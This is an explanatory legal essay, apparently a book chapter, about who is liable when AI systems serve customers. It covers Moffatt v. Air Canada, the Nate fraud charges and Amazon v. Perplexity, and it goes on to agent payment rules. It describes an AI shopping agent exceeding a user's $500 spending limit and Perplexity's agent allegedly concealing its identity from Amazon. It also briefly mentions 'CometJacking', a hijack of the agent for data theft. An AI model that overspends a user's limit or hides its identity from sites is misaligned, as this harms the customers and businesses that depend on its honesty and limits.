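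## Air Canada's chatbot and the Nate shopping app

The chatbot on Air Canada's website, like the AI on non-emergency phone lines, dealt with customers without an employee in the conversation. In November 2022 it gave a bereaved customer wrong advice about a refund, and Air Canada later argued that it was not liable for the advice. Nate, an American shopping app, allegedly misled customers about the system itself. It advertised that AI completed their purchases, while workers overseas allegedly typed in the orders.

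### The chatbot's advice and the page it linked to

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website, and asked the chatbot about the reduced fares the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued" by filling in a refund form. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) quotes this reply from a screenshot.

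The reply gave the wrong advice, but its words "bereavement fares" linked to another page of the airline's website that had the correct rule. The policy did not cover requests made after travel was complete.

Moffatt also phoned the airline that day. An employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way (all amounts in this case are in Canadian dollars). The evidence does not show whether the employee mentioned when a customer had to apply.

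Moffatt flew out on 12 November, applied for the reduced fare on 17 November and flew home the next day. On a literal reading of the web page, the trip was not yet complete when Moffatt applied, but the tribunal did not explore this. The airline refused the refund. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent the screenshot, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The representative said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but the airline still did not pay the refund.

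### Air Canada's argument about responsibility

Moffatt, who had no lawyer, claimed $880 at the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia. Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

Tribunal member Christopher Rivers thought Air Canada's argument amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The argument he recorded was broader than this interpretation and even harder to defend, because it would also have protected the airline when a human employee misled a customer.

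Rivers replied that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it appeared on a fixed page or in a chat. He treated the chatbot as one of the airline's ways of giving information to customers, so there was no responsibility gap and he didn't need a theory of machine responsibility.

### Negligent misrepresentation

Moffatt's claim depended on negligent misrepresentation, a civil wrong with five elements.

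| What Moffatt had to show | What the tribunal found |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed a duty of care | It did, because it was providing a service to a consumer |
| The information was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The chatbot's advice contradicted the airline's own web page |
| The airline was negligent | It had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on the information | A customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not |
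| Relying on it caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price |

Air Canada's best point was that the correct rule was one click away. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust its web page more than its chatbot, or why they should have to check one against the other. His reply is persuasive, especially because the chatbot had given a clear answer with a specific deadline.

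The finding of negligence has less support, because a company can take reasonable care and still make a mistake. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so Rivers could not examine how the airline had written or tested the answers. Most of his reasoning on this point concerns reliance, explaining why Moffatt did not have to look elsewhere. The result was still fair, because only the airline knew what care it had taken and it offered no evidence of any. A company with good testing records might defend itself more successfully against a similar claim.

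A contract term might also help a company defend such a claim. Air Canada relied on its tariff, which contains its terms of carriage, but did not supply the relevant text. Rivers rejected the defence for lack of evidence, so his decision leaves open whether a suitable term could have protected the airline.

### The award and its arithmetic

The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and the reduced price. Rivers accepted a reduced fare of $380 per flight, before taxes and charges, because Air Canada was best placed to prove a different figure but had not. The amounts in the decision add up as follows.

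| | Vancouver to Toronto | Toronto to Vancouver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price paid | $794.98 | $845.38 | $1,640.36 |
| Reduced price | $464.23 | $505.25 | $969.48 |
| Difference | $330.75 | $340.13 | $670.88 |

The tribunal awarded only $650.88. It appears to have made two $10 mistakes, both in the airline's favour. It gave the total paid as $1,630.36 and the reduced price of the first flight as $474.23. Moffatt had used the right total, but the tribunal wrongly corrected it. With $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, Air Canada had to pay $812.02.

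Moffatt risked far less than Alain Job did when he sued Halifax, and had better evidence. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's advice, whereas Job depended on his bank's records. A customer who gets wrong advice from a voice system may have no such proof.

### The decision's limited weight

The tribunal is not a court, as Business Law Today points out, and courts do not have to follow its decisions. Five days after the ruling, Hedley (2024) discussed it in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list on the law of obligations. He called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem "only rather superficially", but he expected it to be the first of many similar cases.

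The lawyer Barry Sookman sees the Air Canada ruling as a small step in the law. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, writes that earlier law had focused on people's liability for automated tools they had programmed in advance. The step is larger for chatbots that use language models. An airline can read a fixed answer before publishing it, but it can't read in advance every new answer a language model composes, so reasonable care would have to include testing the chatbot and checking its conversations with customers.

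### Britain's guidance on AI agents

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in the UK, published advice on these checks on 9 March 2026. The advice, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent.

A retailer therefore can't answer a complaint by sending the customer to its software supplier. The retailer might recover its losses from the supplier if their contract allows it, but the customer does not have to work out which of them caused the mistake. CK, by contrast, had to deal with both a credit agency and a phone company in Austria.

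The CMA recommends testing an agent before using it and monitoring it afterwards. Someone with appropriate experience should regularly review its exchanges with customers, along with any complaints. For an agent that processes refunds, the reviewer should check that its decisions reflect the customer's request and any differences in time limits or amounts due. Air Canada's chatbot got a time limit of this kind wrong. If a reviewer finds a problem, the business should correct the agent's instructions or procedures quickly, especially if the agent deals with many people or vulnerable customers.

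The CMA calls this having "a human in the loop", but its examples describe regular reviews and do not require a person to approve each answer before the customer sees it. Suppose a reviewer reads a random 2% of conversations and always recognises a mistake. If the agent keeps repeating the same wrong advice, about 50 customers will receive it, on average, before the reviewer finds an example. If the agent makes a mistake only once, the reviewer has a 98% chance of missing it. Regular review therefore works well for finding a faulty fixed answer, but poorly for finding false answers that a language model occasionally makes up. Complaints can reveal some of those, but only if customers realise the advice was wrong.

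A business that breaks consumer protection law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate the customers affected. One wrong answer would hardly justify the maximum fine, but giving the same answer to thousands of people might lead to a large one.

*CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, by the law firm RPC, notes that the guidance is not legally binding. The guidance explains how the CMA understands existing law, and the CMA's enforcement powers come from the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. It mainly covers agents that businesses use to deal with customers. Software acting for the buyer raises further questions about whose instructions it should follow.

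The CMA also wants businesses to tell customers that they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions, and not to overstate the role of AI. American prosecutors accuse Nate's founder of overstating it to investors.

### Nate's purchasing assistants

Albert Saniger founded Nate in 2018. Its app was supposed to let people buy from any online shop with a single tap. A customer who had found a pair of trainers would press "buy", and AI would choose the right size, enter the billing and delivery details and confirm the order. Nate charged $1 per transaction, Morris reported in *'AI' Shopping Startup Exaggerated Tech Capabilities to Potential Investors*, an investigation by the news site The Information.

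In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Saniger with one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that Nate used hundreds of contractors, known as "purchasing assistants", in a call centre in the Philippines to complete purchases by hand, and that the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent". Nate had bought AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but prosecutors say it was never able to complete purchases consistently.

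The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, brought a civil case at the same time. According to its complaint (SEC, 2025), an investor asked Saniger in February 2020 how often a person had to get involved. He allegedly replied that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, excluding problems such as declined cards, and more than 99% of the time for the company's target customers and the sites they used most. In June 2021 an employee messaged him that the rate was "essentially zero".

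Investors who tried the app could not tell whether software or a person had filled in the form, because a successful order looks the same either way. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to make sure test purchases went through. He also allegedly gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so workers could complete those people's later orders promptly.

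In autumn 2021 Nate started using bots, simpler programs that could buy only from websites Nate had specifically trained them on. The SEC says that a significant share of orders then went through without manual work. This may explain why Engadget's *Tech founder charged with fraud for 'AI'* gives a different figure. It cites The Information's sources, who said that people handled between 60% and 100% of transactions during 2021. The automation rate could have been near zero in June and higher by December.

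Prosecutors say Saniger raised more than $40 million, and the SEC says more than $42 million, of which about $34 million came in the 2021 funding round. He also sold about $3 million of his own shares. After The Information's report in June 2022, Nate could not complete another funding round. The company closed in January 2023, and investors lost nearly all they had invested.

### Saniger's defence and the case in 2026

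Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025, and the court released him on a $250,000 bond that lets him live in Spain (MLex, *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges*, 2025). The allegations remain unproven.

Saniger's earlier account of the business suggests a possible defence. According to *The First Real Test*, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, he allegedly said after the 2022 report that Nate used people only to assess payment risks, label data, help train its AI and complete purchases in certain "edge cases". If that was true, Nate resembled the shop that let software settle the clear orders and sent the doubtful ones to analysts. The dispute would then be about how many orders were exceptions and what Saniger knew. Nate's dashboard of automation figures could help answer both questions. Prosecutors say he restricted access to it and told staff that the figures were a trade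 secret.

Both cases were still at an early stage in mid-2026. Pretrial motions in the criminal case were due in September, and the court had set a status conference for 5 November 2026. Quinn Emanuel considers the criminal case the first about a company's claims to use AI that is heading for trial instead of a settlement, so it could test when such claims count as fraud.

### What customers lose when human work is hidden

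Concealing the workers affects customers' privacy. A contractor completing a checkout by hand would need to know what the customer was buying and where to send it, and might need the payment details. The charges do not specify exactly what Nate's contractors could see. Someone buying medicine might let software handle the order but not want a stranger in a call centre to read it. Other customers would not mind, since a shop's own staff also read delivery addresses. Customers who don't know about the workers can't ask who they are or how the company stops them from misusing the information.

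Hiding human work also makes mistakes harder to correct. If software misreads a shop's size menu, an engineer may need to change the program before it repeats the mistake for other customers. If a worker clicks the wrong size, the company needs to correct that order and perhaps train its workers better. Customer service staff who believe that AI placed the order may look for the wrong kind of fault. The SEC alleges that Saniger told the engineers working on automation not to discuss its progress with other employees, so most staff did not know how the system worked.

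According to the indictment, quoted by PhilSTAR Life, a natural disaster in the Philippines in October 2021 caused a backlog of customers' orders, and Saniger had an employee set up a backup call centre in Romania. Customers whose orders were supposedly being placed by AI would have had no reason to connect the delay with a disaster in another country.

The company should answer to the customer whether software or a worker made the mistake. But to explain a worker's mistake accurately, it has to admit that the worker exists. A company that hides its workers can pass off their mistakes as technical faults. It can also blame them internally for problems caused by understaffing, and no outsider can check either claim. Some British employers did the opposite and overstated the human part in their recruitment decisions. Either way, outsiders need records of who or what handled each case, because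 they can't tell from the result alone.

### Investors' losses and shoppers' losses

The American charges concern only what Saniger told investors.

| | Investors | Shoppers |
|---|---|---|
| What they paid for | A share in technology that could handle many more orders cheaply | Someone or something to complete a checkout |
| Why hidden workers mattered | Labour costs would rise with the number of orders | Strangers might see their details, and orders could be slow |
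| What they could lose | The whole investment | The fee, some privacy, or an item they wanted |
| Claims in the charges of April 2025 | Securities fraud and wire fraud | None |

At a fee of $1 per order, a worker who completes 15 orders an hour brings in $15, and handling twice as many orders takes twice as many workers. Working software could handle the extra orders at little additional cost. Investors were paying for that possibility, while a shopper who received the right trainers on time had most of what the app promised.

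A verdict either way would therefore not establish whether shoppers lost money or whether Nate had told them the truth. Shoppers could still object that a false description had led them to share their details. A British company that made similar claims to its customers today would risk breaking consumer law, even if it had never raised money from investors.

In December 2022, The Verge (2022) reported that content creators had complained of shopping credit disappearing from their Nate accounts, a problem unrelated to who typed in the orders. One said they had $4,000 left to spend. Nate had not answered the publication's questions when the article appeared, and it closed the following month, leaving anyone still owed credit with little chance of getting it back.

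## AI agents that shop for the customer and Amazon v. Perplexity

Nate allegedly passed off work done by people as the work of software. Amazon accuses another AI company, Perplexity, of disguising its shopping agent as an ordinary customer in Amazon's store. Their lawsuit is about who enters a website when a customer tells an agent to shop there. It won't settle who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing, which depends on laws that mostly predate such agents.

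### How Perplexity's assistant shops

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional AI assistant that can find products and carry out tasks on websites. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, described the assistant in an opinion quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction*. A purchase from Amazon has five steps:

1. The customer logs in to Amazon and tells the assistant what to find.
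2. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers analyse the screenshots and send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The customer's browser follows the instructions and sends its own requests to Amazon.
5. The customer authorises the purchase.

According to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*, Perplexity says in its appeal brief that the assistant can't log in by itself and needs extra manual authorisation to buy anything. The Indian Express's *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes an agent that can log in to accounts and place orders. The difference matters because a customer who leaves the ordering to the agent controls only the instruction and doesn't take the final step of approving each order.

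Even a customer who approves the order may never see the products that the assistant passed over. Amazon receives requests from the customer's own browser and account.

### Amazon's complaint and the March injunction

In August 2025 Amazon complained to Perplexity that Amazon's Conditions of Use require AI agents to act openly in its store. A browser can identify itself to a website with a short line of text called a user-agent string. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) says Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise and block its assistant.

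In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of deliberately evading identification and so interfering with Amazon's security work. It objected that Perplexity's terms claimed broad rights to collect passwords and payment details but disclaimed responsibility for data security. It also complained that the assistant made shopping worse, for example by not offering to add a product to an existing delivery.

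Amazon sued four days later. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* adds that the complaint cited press reports of security flaws. One described "CometJacking", an attack that takes over the assistant to steal data. Another said Comet would open a link in an obvious phishing email and ask its user for bank details.

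These are serious risks for customers, but Amazon sued under a law about breaking into computers, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Amazon made a similar claim under a Californian law.

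Perplexity called the lawsuit a "bald attempt" to stop customers from using an agent that doesn't look at advertisements. Amazon disputed this, according to *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers* (Yona, 2026). Amazon could have sued both because an agent that evades identification is a security problem and because one that ignores advertisements is a commercial problem.

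On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued. She thought Amazon was likely to win because it had not allowed the assistant into customers' password-protected accounts, even though the customers had. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it on 17 March until the appeal was over, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

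### The Ninth Circuit's decision that the user enters the store

On appeal, Perplexity argued that its computers never contacted Amazon's. Amazon's expert had conceded that there were "no direct requests from Perplexity hosts to Amazon.com". The digital rights group EFF supported Perplexity in its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), as did Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and three other organisations.

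Amazon's lawyer replied that Perplexity was behaving differently from its competitors. Courthouse News' *Perplexity AI asks Ninth Circuit to allow shopping tool on Amazon* quotes him as saying that Brave and Microsoft Edge, two browsers with the same capabilities, refuse, for security reasons, to enter Amazon's store when a user tells them to.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. They concluded, as quoted in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a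 person". The court therefore had to decide whether the user or Perplexity had accessed Amazon. It decided that the user had, because "access" means entering the computer system itself and only the user's browser communicated with Amazon.

The court based this distinction partly on two earlier cases about Facebook. In *Power Ventures*, a company was liable under the CFAA after its own systems caused messages to be sent on Facebook. In *BrandTotal*, a browser extension collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer, and the company behind it was not liable for that. Perplexity's assistant does more than the extension did, but it too works without direct contact between the company's servers and the website.

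The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA carries criminal penalties, so Amazon's interpretation might have made it a crime for customers to use an AI browser in their own accounts.

Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the judges either. According to Cooley's summary, they found the claim that the assistant might miss the best price or product weak and abstract, and the cybersecurity concerns unconvincing. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

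The decision makes sense for a law against hacking, because the customers were entitled to use their own accounts. But it depends heavily on whose computers send the requests to Amazon. If the same assistant ran in a browser on Perplexity's servers, those servers would contact Amazon directly, and a court might find that Perplexity had accessed the store, even though the customer gave the same instruction and received the same product.

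The court's treatment of the Californian law is less convincing. That law also covers a person who causes access, and the court treated the user alone as the relevant person. The user's instruction does cause the browser's requests, but so do Perplexity's servers, which choose the steps that lead the browser to make each request.

### Access to the store and liability for the purchase

The judges wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They ruled only on access under the two hacking laws, based on the evidence available at an early stage of the case. The result might differ for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose servers contacted the website directly. The judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions under other laws, including tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence.

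A footnote adds that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. In an earlier case, LinkedIn enforced such terms against a company called hiQ. The Ninth Circuit had ruled that hiQ did not break the CFAA by copying public data from LinkedIn, but a lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ, according to Ropes & Gray.

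Amazon's terms bind its customers, so the ruling could expose them to claims. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, raises this risk in comments on McCarthy's article. He worries that people could break website rules without knowing it, but he also sees why the law might support a website that has clearly refused to admit agents. Customers may struggle to understand why an ordinary purchase in their own account could breach a contract.

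Three separate disputes can therefore follow from one purchase.

| Question | Possible claim | What the August ruling decided |
|---|---|---|
| Did Perplexity enter Amazon's computers? | Amazon against Perplexity, under the hacking laws | Probably not, if the requests come from the user's browser |
| Did the customer break Amazon's rules? | Amazon against the customer, under its terms | Nothing, but Amazon may set such rules |
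| Who pays if the agent buys the wrong thing? | The customer against the seller, the bank or Perplexity | Nothing |

A customer who "accessed" Amazon through the assistant could still have a good claim against Perplexity for a bad purchase. The customer could also complain that the assistant had ignored a spending limit, even if Amazon had allowed the assistant.

### Amazon's amended lawsuit and the block on Muse

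On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. The court refused on 10 September, leaving its decision in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), the complaint accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

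Eslinger (2026) reports in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* that, at a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable. In *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, published on 1 December, Eslinger (2026) reports that the judge has since dismissed part of the amended lawsuit but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to go ahead. If the assistant reaches Amazon by a different route on those devices, the August ruling may not protect Perplexity there.

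Amazon has also blocked Muse, an AI agent from Meta, a much larger company than Perplexity. The block began on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that using an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to.

Amazon says Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said in its launch announcement that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods, because it uses them from secure storage. The two statements don't directly conflict, since a system can store a password without giving the AI model access to it.

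Amazon argues that apps which buy from other businesses should respect those businesses' decisions about whether to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. The comparison has some force, but a delivery app is a business that takes orders from many people, whereas Comet also resembles a browser that one person uses in their own account. Amazon has a commercial interest too. According to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026), Amazon builds its own automated shopping tools, and rival agents could cost it sales and advertising revenue by choosing other shops.

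### Tests of shopping agents

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in April 2026 that shopping agents often got prices and other data wrong. He was describing competitors' products, but independent tests from 2025 also found many mistakes.

*WebMall* (2025) gave agents 91 tasks in four simulated online shops, such as finding the cheapest offer for a product and completing a checkout. The best configurations completed 75% of the basic tasks and 53% of the advanced ones, which involved vaguer requirements or looking for substitutes. *ShoppingBench* (2025) used a catalogue of more than 2.5 million real products and included tasks with budgets and discount vouchers. GPT-4.1, then one of OpenAI's leading models, succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks.

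An agent can also complete a purchase and still choose badly. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), researchers changed the position, price and labels of products on a simulated shopping page. A product's position affected how often agents chose it, even though position has no bearing on quality. Different models favoured different columns of the page, so two customers with identical instructions could get different products if they used different agents.

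These percentages do not measure a customer's chance of losing money today, because models have improved considerably since 2025, the shops were simulated, and many failures would have produced no purchase. But even a low error rate adds up when people delegate routine shopping. If an agent makes a costly mistake in 1% of purchases, a customer who makes 40 purchases a year through it has a 33% chance of at least one such mistake that year, since 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ is about 0.33.

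### A $520 ticket and a $500 limit

Suppose a customer in the United States gives a shopping agent her card details and tells it to buy a concert ticket for at most $500. The agent buys one for $520 without asking her. Nobody has stolen anything and the ticket is genuine, but she wants her money back.

**The contract with the seller.** Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every American state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that acts without review by an individual, which fits her shopping agent well. Its official comments treat such a program as a tool and make the person who uses it responsible for the results. The seller would therefore probably be right to say that she bought the ticket, because it had no way of knowing about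 her limit.

The Act does let an individual escape the effect of her own error in an automated transaction, such as ordering 11 tickets instead of one, if the other side's system gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. Her lawyer could argue that the agent's mistake counts as hers. But most checkouts show the total before the buyer confirms, so the argument would usually fail even if a court accepted that an agent's error could qualify.

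Agency law, which governs people who act for others, leads to a similar result for a different reason. If she had sent her nephew with a secret limit of $500, the seller could often hold her to the purchase because the nephew appeared to have authority. However, American agency law generally treats a computer program as its user's instrument, not as a legal agent. Lawyers can therefore disagree about which body of law applies even when they agree that the seller should keep the money.

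Regulation E protects debit card customers from "unauthorized" transfers, which are those started by someone other than the customer, without actual authority and with no benefit to the customer. It excludes transfers by anyone to whom the customer "furnished" the card or other means of access, unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer use it. Under the official commentary, a customer who gives a relative or co-worker her card and permission to use it is fully liable if they exceed that permission.

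The nephew's $520 ticket would therefore be her problem. Whether the same goes for software is unsettled, because the regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation. There are at least three ways to read it:

- The agent is her tool, so she started the transfer herself. She pays.
- The company that runs the agent is the person to whom she gave the card, and it exceeded her permission. She pays.
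- The company started the transfer, but she gave the card only to a program, which is not a person. The exclusion does not apply, and the bank may have to refund her.

Only the third reading helps her, and it is the weakest. It treats the software as part of the company when the payment starts but as something separate when she hands over the card. She would also have to show that she got no benefit from the ticket, which would be very difficult if she went to the concert.

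The Ninth Circuit described Perplexity's assistant as a tool, which supports the first reading, but doesn't decide the matter because the court was interpreting a different law. A bank also shouldn't refuse her claim just because an agent was involved. It still has a duty to investigate, which Bank of America neglected, and it may find that someone else caused the payment.

If an attacker had hijacked the agent and bought a ticket for himself, the customer would have a much stronger case. The attacker is a person, she gave him no authority, and she got nothing from the purchase. The bank might see the same card, device and agent either way, so it would need to know what the agent had read and done before the payment.

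For credit cards, the equivalent rule is Regulation Z, which generally limits her liability for unauthorised use to $50. Its definition of unauthorised use is less favourable to her in one respect, because use is authorised if the person had actual, implied or apparent authority. Under the official commentary, the cardholder is again liable when someone she trusted with the card exceeds the authority she gave. The same question arises about software, and she would probably lose here too.

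A credit card could still help if the seller had done something wrong, such as advertising the ticket at $480 and adding a mandatory $40 fee at checkout. Since May 2025, a Federal Trade Commission rule has required sellers of live-event tickets to advertise the full price. Regulation Z lets cardholders raise some complaints about a seller against the card issuer, within limits on the price, the distance from the customer's home and the part of the bill still unpaid. It also treats a charge as a billing error if the seller did not deliver the purchase as agreed. Neither protection applies when an honest seller delivered exactly the ticket the agent ordered.

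A customer whose shopping agent ignored her spending limit has the best moral argument against the company behind the agent. That company could have made the agent check the total before paying, whereas the seller and the bank may never have seen her instruction. But she would have to prove what she told the agent and overcome any contract term that excludes the company's liability for mistakes.

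She would also have to prove her loss. If she would have paid $500 for the same seat, she has lost $20. If she would rather have stayed at home, she has lost $520 minus whatever she can resell the ticket for. Few people would sue over either amount, so most customers would benefit more from a quick refund from the company than from a right to sue.

Air Canada was held liable for its chatbot's error because the airline was using the chatbot to inform customers. A shopping agent acts for the buyer, so holding the seller liable would make the seller pay for another company's error.

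### Signed records in Google's Agent Payments Protocol

The dispute over the ticket is easier to resolve if everyone can see what the customer told the agent. In September 2025, Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which records these instructions in "mandates", digital documents with a cryptographic signature.

If the customer is present, the agent finds a ticket and the seller prepares a cart with the exact item and price. The seller signs the cart to confirm that it will honour those terms. The customer then reviews the cart on her device and signs a Cart Mandate. The card network and the bank receive a separate Payment Mandate, which records that an AI agent was involved and whether the customer was present.

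If she wants the agent to buy later without asking her, she signs an Intent Mandate. The mandate sets out what the agent may buy and on what conditions, such as a maximum price and an expiry date. The agent can complete the purchase when it finds something that meets those conditions.

A signature works like this:

s = Sign(k, m)

Verify(K, m, s) = true or false

Here m is the mandate, and k is the private key needed to produce a valid signature, which should stay on the customer's device. Anyone who has the matching public key, K, can check the signature. If anyone changes $500 to $520 in m after she has signed it, the check fails.

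The customer's own expert could therefore check a signed mandate without the bank's help, if somebody had kept it, whereas Alain Job's expert could not check the codes from his Halifax card that way.

If the customer signed a cart mandate for the $520 ticket, she approved that price, whatever she had said earlier. If she signed an intent mandate with a $500 maximum, the record shows that the agent exceeded it. A seller or bank that received this record before the payment could have compared the two amounts and refused. A seller that had the record would also find it harder to say that it could not have known her limit.

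Other disputes are about what the mandate means. If it sets a limit of "about $500", or doesn't specify whether the limit includes fees, the signature proves only that the customer agreed to those words. The agent may have written the mandate from a longer conversation and left out something she cared about. She can read it before signing, but people often approve long documents without reading them.

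The signature can't show who was holding the device, because a thief who unlocks the customer's phone can produce the same valid signature. It also doesn't show that the agent searched properly, or that a web page hadn't tricked it into ignoring a cheaper ticket. Even with a perfect record of the mistake, who must pay for it depends on the law, the contracts and the card networks' rules.

### Spending limits on the card

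A limit in the payment system can stop the purchase before anyone needs evidence. In 2025 Visa and Mastercard introduced services that give an agent a token, a substitute for the card number that works only under set conditions. Visa's service lets customers set spending limits and other conditions. If the token for the concert ticket has a $500 limit, the network or the bank can decline a $520 charge even if the agent decided to make it.

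The advantage of this fixed rule is that the agent can't reinterpret it. A badly worded request or a malicious web page may change what the agent tries to buy, but not the amount the token permits, a threshold the customer has in effect set herself.

She still has to set the right kind of limit. A $500 limit on each payment would allow the agent to buy three $200 tickets, for $600 in total, while a $500 limit on total spending would stop the third. Neither would stop it from buying a $480 ticket for the wrong night. A limit can also block a purchase she would have wanted, such as a $501 ticket for the last seat. Her own limit causes this false positive, and the agent could deal with it by asking her.

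### The payer's consent in Britain and the EU

British and EU law starts with whether the payer consented to the payment, a question that suits this dispute better. Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it in the form and by the procedure agreed with the bank. The EU's Payment Services Directive has the same test. The bank must normally refund a payment made without consent, although a customer who was fraudulent or grossly negligent can lose that protection.

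Suppose a customer in France gives an agent a limit of €500 and it finds a ticket for €520. For many online payments, EU rules require the bank to authenticate the customer in a way that is linked to the specific amount and payee. The exemption for low-risk payments stops at €500, so the bank could not use it here. If her banking app shows €520 and she approves it, she has consented to €520. Her earlier instruction may help her in a dispute with the agent's provider but not with the bank.

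The outcome is less certain if she has agreed that the agent or the seller can take payments later without her. The bank could say that she consented to the whole arrangement. She could reply that she consented only to payments of up to €500, but that depends on whether the limit was part of the procedure she had agreed with the bank. A limit on the payment token is much more likely to qualify than one she typed only into the agent's chat window, which probably would not.

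Both sets of rules also give the customer a right to a refund for payments that the seller initiates or that she makes through the seller. The right applies if her authorisation did not specify the exact amount and the payment was more than she could reasonably have expected, given her past spending and the circumstances. She has eight weeks to ask for the refund. The rule fits a case in which a customer approves an AI agent's purchase before anyone knows the price, although lawmakers did not write it for AI agents. If she expected to pay €500 for a ticket, the rule would help her more if it cost €900 than if it cost €520, since an extra 4% may not be unreasonable.

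These rules leave room for disagreement, but a court can apply them without first deciding whether software is a person to whom the customer gave her card.

### New rules or a clearer reading of the old ones

Ropes & Gray reports growing interest in American legislation on AI agents, mainly because of the limits of the hacking law. The case for new rules is at least as strong for payments. Under the more natural readings of Regulations E and Z, the customer bears the loss when an agent overspends, even if she gave it a clear limit and had no way to check its work. Those rules are based on the assumption that she can judge the character of a relative or co-worker before handing over a card. She knows far less about an agent, and its developer can change its behavior with an update.

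The case for keeping the existing rules is that they already cover people who exceed their authority, and that a customer who delegates is better placed than the bank to decide whom or what to trust. A bank that had to refund every purchase a customer blamed on an agent would also attract false claims. Someone who regretted buying a $520 ticket could claim to have given the agent a $500 limit. Bank of America's experience shows how badly a bank can treat honest customers when it fears that many claims are false.

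Signed mandates and token limits reduce that problem because they set the customer's limit before the purchase. One modest change would be to treat a payment as unauthorised when it exceeds a limit that the bank or card network had received in a form it could check. The bank would refund the customer and could recover the money from the agent's provider under a contract between them. In the United States, regulators could probably do much of this by adding examples about AI agents to the official commentary, which would be quicker than passing a new law.

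This would not help a customer whose agent bought a poor product within the limit. A bank has no particular ability to judge whether a $480 seat behind a pillar was a reasonable choice. That complaint is about the quality of the agent's service, and the company that sells the agent should answer it, as a human personal shopper would.

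## Who answers when no one person decided

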